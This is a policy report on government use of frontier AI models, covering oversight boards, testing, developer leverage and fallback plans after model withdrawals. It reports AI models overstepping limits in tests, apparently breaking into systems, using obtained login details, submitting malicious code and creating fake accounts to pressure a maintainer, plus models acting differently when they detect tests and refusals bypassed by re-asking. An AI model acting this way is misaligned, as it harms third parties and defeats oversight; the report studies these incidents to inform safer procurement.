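If the board finds a slant that instructions cannot correct, it can ask the developer to change the model's training. If the developer refuses, the board can publish its test results, which other customers could use when choosing a model. A developer may also accept a correction more readily from an independent board than from a minister, because it would not appear to be taking political orders.

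GOV.UK Chat answers only from published guidance, and a service like that probably doesn't need its own board. The office could publish its instructions and let an existing ombudsman hear complaints. A general assistant for schools, or one that discusses public policy, needs stronger protection because its staff make many more editorial choices.

The board can run paired tests every month to check whether ministers have captured the service. If, for example, the agent declines 2 per cent of questions that criticise the opposition's record but 9 per cent of those that criticise the government's, the board should look for a recent change in the instructions or the model and ask who requested it. The board should also investigate any case where answers about the cut in rent support become more favourable to it just after the minister complains, although no new evidence has appeared. Other warning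 signs are the head of service leaving soon after a dispute with ministers, or the government starting to set the budget one year at a time.

The developer could also capture the service, particularly if its engineers help write the editorial code or choose the tests. It has a commercial interest in what citizens hear about AI. The board should therefore ask the agent whether governments ought to fine AI developers or delay their releases for longer testing, and compare its answers with a rival model's.

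## Testing a model the state does not own

An independent board can find a political slant by asking the benefits office's agent enough questions, because the slant appears in the answers. Other safety problems never appear in anything the office can see. The three break-ins by Claude that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during hacking tests, in an environment that an outside partner had accidentally left connected to the internet, so no customer could have discovered them from its own logs.

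Anthropic also had trouble finding the break-ins. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which recorded a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

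### What running the service reveals

An office that keeps good logs can learn things about the agent's mistakes that the developer usually doesn't know. It can match each of the agent's recommendations with any appeal that followed, to learn which mistakes led people to lose money or a home. If the developer updates the model in March, the office can check whether the agent makes mistakes more often in April on claims with irregular earnings.

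Live records also have an advantage over laboratory tests, because a real claimant's question gives the agent no hint that it is being tested. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. METR (2026) raised this weakness when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

But the office sees the model only on the office's own tasks and with the model's safeguards on. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, the testers ran the leading closed models with their outer safeguards off, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. One set of 41 tasks used recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the tasks, while Kimi managed it on none. An ordinary customer who tried the same tasks would probably have met refusals, and could not have told whether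 the model was able to do them.

Even specialists can learn only a limited amount about a model from outside the company that developed it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, through an interface like the one customers use. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, and METR drew on a little extra evidence from Anthropic to support its judgement.

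| Safety claim | Can the office check it alone? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles claims correctly | Yes | Nothing |
| An update has not made the agent worse | Yes, if it can run both versions | Early access to the new version |
| Safeguards stop harmful requests | Partly, by attacking its own service | Results from specialist attackers |
| The model could not help much with a cyberattack | No | A copy with safeguards off |
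| The model did no harm in the developer's tests | No | The developer's internal transcripts |
| Training has not taught the model to behave well only when tested | No | Training records and long access to the model |
| The next model will be safe to release | No | Access before release |

### How government testers get access

Government testers can check some of the claims that the office cannot, and they get access through separate agreements, not purchasing contracts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary cooperation. Leading developers accepted the idea of government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A year later, long before GOV.UK Chat opened in the official app, AISI published the results of tests it had run on a Claude model before the model's release. Britain's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover both security research and the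 use of AI in public services, but they are not legally binding and do not make testing depend on a sale.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency, works in a similar way. Tillipman describes how CAISI and its predecessor have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, before and after release, under agreements from 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated both agreements and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Anthropic was still taking part even though the Pentagon was refusing to buy from it, which is good evidence that a government does not have to be a customer to get access. The developer must still consent, and one that hopes for government contracts has an extra reason to do so.

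In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to help the purchasing agency GSA evaluate models for USAi, the platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. This can help agencies without their own laboratory, because CAISI's staff know far more about frontier models than a typical buyer does. Tillipman does not mention the agreement creating any new rights over developers.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the most important decision to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking. Its director now decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities call for special handling. The director consults other officials, including the standards agency's, and relies on a classified benchmark. Developers may volunteer a model for assessment, but the order does not prevent the director from designating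 one they did not volunteer. Officials share assessment results with developers "as appropriate".

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though testing continued. The halt was either partial or short, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the joint assessment is little evidence of whether CAISI may still publish criticism of an American one.

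An agency that buys a covered model would know that the NSA considers the model's hacking abilities serious, but not how serious they are or what evidence the NSA relied on. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers could otherwise prepare their models for them. But she wants CAISI to publish the testing method and accredited outside testers to apply it, with the NSA supplying the classified details.

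### When the testers had an incident of their own

Government testers can also provoke behaviour that a ministry should not try to provoke. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, with its cyber safeguards off. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model did no actual harm. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 19 actions involved agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

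In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

These results bear on a disagreement about what caused the summer's break-ins. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran OpenAI's test, because they reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the models, which then pursued the goal they had been given. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's claim that Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames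 the company's security but also faults in its models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A customer needs to know which explanation is right, because a developer can repair its test environment without changing the model it sells, whereas a fault in the model reaches every customer.

### GPT-5.6 in American agencies

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, at first to about 20 vetted partners (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026). OpenAI judged Sol, the strongest version, to be better at finding and fixing security flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Government experts tested the model for some weeks, and Stan reports that the Commerce Department then cleared it for wide release. A White House official disputed this,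 telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July and federal agencies got it the next day. The agencies needed no new security approval because FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, in this case ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI could add a new model under the existing certificate. The models reached all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services in late July.

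By 22 July OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Sol took part. The first agencies had access to the model about twelve days before that disclosure, although news coverage in August gave the impression that agencies had adopted it weeks after the attack. When they got access, they could already have read OpenAI's published assessment. The government testers presumably knew more, but nobody has said publicly what they found or whether they told the agencies.

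FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded on 23 July by telling a conference that if a company approached security in that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". This was a serious threat because FedRAMP controls entry to that market. However, there is no public record of an agency asking OpenAI for new evidence, repeating its tests, restricting the model or suspending it, though some may have asked for evidence in private. In September GSA widened its deal with OpenAI, offering federal, state, local and tribal governments half-price use with no minimum order. The deal includes GSA's AI terms, which the agency describes as a way to protect government data.

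The case is weak evidence that using a model gives a government leverage over its developer. The agencies were already customers at the time of the disclosure, and their approval process gave them no reason to review the model again. FedRAMP checks how well a service protects government data, and a break-in during OpenAI's own testing does not by itself show that ChatGPT Enterprise leaks data.

### What METR saw and the public did not

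In August 2026, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the catastrophic risks from the company's models and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure that one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

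In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's misalignment rating. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

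The reviewers read the internal version of the report and concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A ministry with only the public version would therefore have overestimated how good the monitoring was. The reviewers themselves had only the internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither.

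METR saw far more for its next review, on AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

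Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, some of its people have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and its criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about access is harder to answer, and it also applies to AISI and CAISI. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

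A ministry can still use such reviews. Before it relies on a developer's published risk report, it can ask AISI or a similar body to read the full version and state whether the withheld parts would change the conclusion. METR did something similar in March 2026, when it read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a report on sabotage risk and judged whether the redactions were reasonable (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

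### A test procedure for the office

The benefits office should test the parts of the system it can see and get a written answer from another party about the rest. The numbers below are illustrative.

| When | What the office tests | What it asks the developer or a government tester | What stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 2,000 past claims; 1,000 attempts to trick the agent; a sealed copy of the service with fake passwords left in it | Who tested this exact version with safeguards off, what they found and what remains secret | More serious errors than caseworkers make; any use of a fake password; no proof that the tested version is the delivered one |
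| At each update | The same claims on both versions; the same attacks, plus new ones | What changed in the training and safeguards, and any incidents since the last version | Clearly more serious errors, overall or for one group of claimants; any attack that used to fail and now works |
| After an incident | The logs, for similar behaviour; a replay in the sealed copy | Whether this version was involved, which safeguards were off and what the developer has changed | Similar behaviour in the logs or the replay; no adequate answer within five working days |

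The office should not infer too much from a run of failed attacks. If each attack has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attacks in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the result. The 508 failed attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 30 successes per 10,000 attempts. Skilled attackers will also do better than the people in the test. The office should therefore restrict the agent's tools so that one successful attack cannot do much damage.

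When the developer updates the model, the office should compare the old and new versions on the claims where they disagree. Suppose the new version corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes but makes 70 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each would be right in about 55 of the 110 disagreements, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 updates. The office should therefore keep the old version and send the 70 claims to the developer. It should also compare results for different groups, such as claimants with irregular earnings. If it compares twenty groups, one may look worse by chance, and a second run on fresh claims will show whether the difference is real.

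The fake passwords check whether the agent will behave as the models did in the Hugging Face break-in, where they obtained login details and used them to go further. If the agent tries one, the office should stop the launch, even if the agent's reasoning shows that it thought this was an exercise, because Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The office should leave tests with the safeguards off to specialists, since even AISI let a model reach real people.

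One named official should have the power to stop all or part of the agent's work without asking a minister. An office running GPT-5.6 on 22 July could have removed the agent's access to outside systems that afternoon and searched the agent's logs for attempts to reach anything beyond the claims database. The agent could have kept drafting letters for caseworkers to check while OpenAI answered the office's questions. If OpenAI had replied that Sol broke in only because its safeguards were reduced, the office could have asked CAISI to test that claim before restoring the agent's access.

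## Preparing for the model to be withdrawn

The benefits office can decide when to restrict its agent, but it may get no warning when someone else withdraws the model. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and customers in every country lost access within hours.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying system on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

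At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

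On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day with a new filter, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as it could. A government that bought Fable through one of those clouds may therefore have waited longer than 19 days.

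The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department relied on two powers. One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department had never before used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

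It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of software was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to cancel the order.

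The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had only got Fable to find a few simple flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic did not mention in its first statement that Fable had also written code to exploit one of them. It disclosed this on 30 June, and added that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

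Anthropic's account is more detailed than the government's, whose letter contained no specifics, but it is based mostly on the company's own tests. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. That is hard to explain if those abilities were the danger, and easier to explain if officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal.

### What Washington obtained and its allies lost

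In more than 99 per cent of cases, Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique that Amazon reported. It applies to everyone who uses Fable, and it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for research. Some of these promises extended existing cooperation.

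This is probably the clearest case of safety leverage in 2026. Anthropic made a general change that, if Sacks is right, it had just refused to make. The government got the change through export law, not as a customer, and the Pentagon had stopped buying from Anthropic months earlier. Foreign customers had obtained nothing comparable. The change made Fable's safeguards stricter, although many users had already complained that they were too strict. It is less certain how much this improved safety, because if Anthropic is right, attackers could use another model to get whatever the blocked technique gave them.

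Other governments had no part in the decision. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

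An allied ministry could have kept its website, database and filters in its own capital and still lost Fable that evening, because each question went to a model on someone else's servers. To guard against the same risk, the US president had already ordered American security agencies, in a memorandum on 5 June, to make sure by contract or otherwise that no company could disable an AI system their staff depend on.

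OpenAI's customers abroad faced a milder version of this problem two weeks later. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first request of its kind before a release. The preview opened on 26 June only to organisations in the United States, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The model became available to everyone else on 9 July.

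A White House official later told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". If so, a foreign ministry had even less recourse than with Fable. OpenAI had only agreed to a request, so the ministry could not apply for a licence or challenge an order in court.

### A copy on the state's own servers

A copy of the model on state servers would probably have kept working after the June letter, because it does not depend on the supplier's cooperation for every answer as a remote service does. As Mayer Brown describes it, the letter required a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within a country. It did not mention switching off a copy that a customer already held lawfully. This has not been tested, because the order affected models that customers used remotely.

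The same export-control law could still affect a local copy. Rozenshtein thinks export controls are better suited to a model's weights than to a remote service, because the weights are the technology itself. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and exempted open-weight models. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before most of it took effect, but kept the legal power to write another.

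| Event | Remote service | Supplier's closed model on a state network | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state bars foreign users | Stops within hours | Probably keeps running, unless the supplier's staff operate it or the software must renew its licence | Keeps running |
| Supplier ends the contract | Stops | State must normally delete the model | No effect, if the state keeps to the model's public licence |
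| State wants a newer version after its supplier has cut it off | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available if the developer publishes one |
| State wants to give an ally a copy | Impossible | Needs the supplier's consent and perhaps an export licence | Depends on the public licence |
| Chips fail | Supplier replaces them | State or supplier must replace them, possibly with controlled imports | State must replace them, possibly with controlled imports |

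A ministry that rents a closed model hosted on its own network should therefore find out whether the software ever has to contact the supplier, for example to renew a licence, and whether the ministry's own staff could keep it running if the supplier's engineers had to leave. Under the Google terms described earlier, Google operates the model, so an order to Google could still stop it.

### Choosing a fallback

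A fallback is useful only if it remains available after whatever removed the first model. An older model from the same developer would have been enough in June, because the order covered only Fable and Mythos. It is the cheapest fallback and the easiest to test, since it behaves similarly to the model it replaces. But it would also become unavailable if the developer went bankrupt, fell out with the ministry or received an order that covered all its models.

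A second licensed supplier protects against the first two of these events, but less well against action by the home state. Between 26 and 30 June, a ministry outside the United States could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's, though it could still use older ones from both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as well. In practice the producing countries are the United States and China. A benefits office could hardly send claimants' records to a Chinese company's servers, so for confidential work it has to rely mainly on the open-weight model as its backup.

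#### A Portuguese test

The best evidence that a local model can run a public service comes from Portugal. Since January 2025, a large technology company has supplied the chatbot on the government website gov.pt, which covers more than 2,300 public services. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built that runs entirely on local machines. They copied the website's pages, wrote a search system for them and passed the results to Gervásio 70B, their own Portuguese version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

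They then put 146 questions to both chatbots, first directly and then with the kind of background people tend to add. "How to communicate an archaeological finding?" became a story about someone who noticed old objects on a walk. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched a correct answer taken from the website. Another 61 questions, such as a request to diagnose depression, tested whether the chatbots declined when they should.

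| | Local model | Commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (out of 5) | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Longer questions (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Improper questions declined | 98% | 100% |

The two performed about equally well. The local model's main fault was being too cautious. It wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered as outside its subject. A much smaller version of Gervásio, with 8 billion parameters, scored below 3 on both kinds of question, so size still mattered.

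The narrow lead is uncertain because the team marked the answers with Llama 3.3, the model from which it had built Gervásio, and Llama may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own. The team compared the chatbots only once, in October 2025, and the commercial one may have improved since.

Speed was a bigger weakness. The team used a machine with ten Nvidia L40 processors. When 100 people used it at once, 95 per cent of them received 100 tokens, a short paragraph, within 30 seconds. With 500 people, the time rose to 89 seconds. In testing, GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to give a whole answer. Branco and colleagues call the cost "comfortably within reach" of government agencies but give no price. These processors have usually sold for under $10,000 each, so ten would cost up to about $100,000, excluding the rest of the machine, electricity and staff.

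The experiment covers only a chatbot that explains published guidance. The benefits office's agent also reads payslips, uses tools and recommends decisions, and a 70-billion-parameter model may not do these tasks as well as the current Claude. The office could keep such a model to answer claimants' questions and return the decisions to caseworkers.

#### Larger open-weight models

For harder work, a state could store a much larger open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On hacking tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The office might therefore find today's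 open-weight models good enough if it was content with its agent half a year ago.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, narrowed the gap a little further. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 per cent on a test of writing code to exploit software flaws, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It also broke all the way through the simulated company network described earlier in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that Kimi can attack a small, badly protected organisation once someone gives it access. The assessment covered only hacking, so a benefits office would have to test for itself how well Kimi reads a payslip.

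Kimi is too large for the Portuguese team's machine. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price per processor, 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A busy national service would need several sets of 64.

States cannot count on the supply of open models either. CEPA, a Washington think tank, is too optimistic in arguing that foreign customers like them because no country can suddenly ban their use. In July, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to object, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week. Both would gain commercially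 if their customers had fewer alternatives. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models. A ministry should therefore keep the weights on its own disks, with enough processors to run them, rather than rely on renting the model from a host abroad.

#### State-trained models and shared capacity

A state that trains its own model is safest from withdrawal, but gets a weaker model for more money. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and the state can still run the adapted model if the original developer disappears. A state that needs a fallback has little reason to start from raw data unless it also wants control over training.

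Several small states could share the processors needed to run a model like Kimi. Sharing works well when members need the machines at different times, but after a withdrawal they will all need them at once. If six countries share enough capacity for two, each will then get a third of what it needs. Members should agree beforehand which services go first, for example emergency housing before letters about overpayments, and use the machines for research or testing the rest of the time.

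### The price of removable safeguards

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which makes it a good fallback but also dangerous. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an attacker and add a filter for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable in less than three weeks. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies that people run themselves. Anyone with some skill can also train the refusals away. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals mostly by asking again. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint assessment.

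A ministry that downloads a model that is already public adds almost nothing to this danger. But it takes over the developer's job of protecting users, so it needs its own filters and staff to watch the logs. Governments that pay for the release of more capable open models, or press developers to publish them, face a harder choice, because attackers can download the same models and no government can recall them. UK AISI values the months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones because defenders can use that time to repair their systems. A state that wants better fallbacks for its offices could avoid shortening that period by spending its money on adapting and protecting existing open models.

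### A layered strategy and what it costs

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states cannot own frontier AI and should instead arrange several partial protections. They give rough costs for four of these protections.

| Protection | What the state pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Machines for open-weight or licensed models in government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
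| Control over data | Legal powers and people to audit AI systems | Modest |
| National versions | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and tasks | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | People who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are order-of-magnitude figures that the two researchers compiled from other people's estimates, so a treasury could not budget from them. But they show that a medium-sized country could afford all four for much less than one frontier training run. The strategy also includes shared regional capacity and ordinary computer security. The researchers think that, for a state with little money, securing critical systems almost certainly buys more protection per pound than training models.

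Their other proposal is to negotiate guarantees of access with the producing state. That state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first and exempt agreed users such as hospitals or cyber defenders. This addresses the cause of the June withdrawal, which no contract with Anthropic could have prevented. But the guarantee depends on that government keeping its word. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could have switched GPS off in a crisis, even though the United States was an ally and offered GPS free. A guarantee is worth having, but a ministry should still keep its fallback.

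### A drill with a time limit

Woodward and Rogoyski urge governments to test the move to a fallback regularly, but do not say how fast it should be. The June order took effect at once and Anthropic's customers got no warning, so the benefits office should plan to get none either. A reasonable target is to resume urgent work within 90 minutes of losing the model. This test is separate from the yearly trial that measures switching costs, which gives engineers weeks to adapt the service.

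The office should first rehearse on an isolated copy of the service. When that works, an official outside the team picks a Friday, waits until 5.21 p.m. and revokes the agent's access to its licensed model without warning the staff. Experienced caseworkers stand by so that no claimant loses a home because of the exercise.

| Time since the cut-off | What the office must have done | The drill fails if |
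|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Noticed the failure, paused all recommendations and told users | Staff first hear of it from a claimant |
| 90 minutes | Started the fallback for urgent questions, on servers the state controls | Any part of the service still needs the old supplier |
| Noon on Monday | Given every half-finished case to a caseworker or the fallback | A case is missing or nobody can read its history |
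| Five working days | Kept serious errors and the backlog below limits set in advance | Either limit is broken |

The last row matters because a fallback that is adequate for an hour may not be adequate for three weeks. Suppose the agent normally handles 3,000 claims a day, the fallback can handle 1,000 and caseworkers can handle another 800. The backlog then grows by 1,200 claims a day. Fable was unavailable for 12 working days, in which time the backlog would reach 14,400. If the restored agent can handle 500 claims a day more than the intake, clearing the backlog would take almost six weeks. With a fallback that handles 2,000 a day, the backlog would reach only 2,400, and the office could clear it in a week.

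The office should also practise switching back to a restored model. Fable returned with a filter that blocked more harmless requests than before, so a service that worked on 12 June might have failed on 1 July in ways its staff had never seen. The restored model should pass the same tests as any other update before it handles live claims again.

### Using the fallback in negotiations

A ready fallback makes the threat behind a safety demand believable, and passing the drill is evidence that the fallback works. The office can strengthen the threat by publishing how long the switch took and how many mistakes the fallback made. A poor result would weaken the office's position, but the developer's engineers could probably guess that the fallback had done badly even if the office didn't publish it.

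A single office with a good fallback can expect to win local changes, such as better records. Its fallback may do more to bring about general changes, by helping the regulator. An office that can switch to a fallback has no reason to ask ministers to delay a suspension, so the state could carry out a threat to suspend the model under safety law.

If an office demands stronger protection against misuse but threatens to switch to a fallback model whose refusals anyone can remove, the developer may doubt that the office is serious. The office should run the same attacks on the fallback as on the licensed model, and add filters to the fallback until the results are close. For any task where the results aren't close, a caseworker should be the fallback instead.

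## Judging national deployments: Britain, Germany, the Emirates and Switzerland

An auditor has to judge from documents how much safety leverage a national programme has gained. The six questions below can be answered from contracts, release notes, logs and organisation charts. They are a better test than official announcements, which describe what a government and a developer hope to do together.

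1. Has the developer made a general change at the state's request? The auditor needs a written request that is older than the change, and evidence that customers elsewhere received the change too.
2. Can the state see test results and incidents? Look for a term that obliges the developer to hand them over, then for a report it has actually handed over.
3. Can the state refuse or reverse an update? The service's records should name the exact version of the model, the date the developer will retire it, and any occasion when staff went back to an older one.
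4. How long can the service run without the developer? A plan is only a prediction, so ask for the result of a drill.
5. Has the state ever used a penalty? Fines, suspensions and withheld payments count. Warnings do not.
6. Is the body that regulates the developer independent of the one that runs the service? Follow both lines of command upwards and see whether they meet in a minister who also promotes AI.

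### Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed agreements with three frontier developers in 2025. None is legally binding, and their safety commitments vary in strength. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides say they will continue joint research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer, and says only that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The strongest wording is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (2025), which gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models. That agreement runs for 36 months.

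Under the Google agreement, taking part will also neither help nor harm the company in competing for government contracts. This stops a developer from using safety promises to win business, but also stops Britain from rewarding Google with business for keeping them. Ministers could still write a safety term into a tender that applied to every bidder. The agreement mentions only one change to a model, a local one, in which Google will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

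The public record is clearer for GOV.UK Chat, at least for the October 2025 pilot. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS), the chatbot ran on one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, so a newer Claude would not replace it until staff changed the setting. GDS tested the answers itself, had AISI try to trick the chatbot, and kept questions and answers for 12 months. But GDS can use that version only until Anthropic or Amazon retires it, and it reached the model through Amazon's data centres in Ireland, not Britain.

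The Government Digital Service (GDS) has already changed developers once. Its trial with small businesses in late 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team was still rebuilding the service then, and GDS describes turning an early prototype made with open-source tools into an application on Amazon's cloud. Changing developers today would affect more people, but still not many. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot was added in May 2026, and that each of them had to opt in. That is less than 1 per cent of the population. Reliance could grow quickly, since *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that 54 per cent of adults use AI tools, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Britain would therefore find it easier to insist on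 better terms now than in five years.

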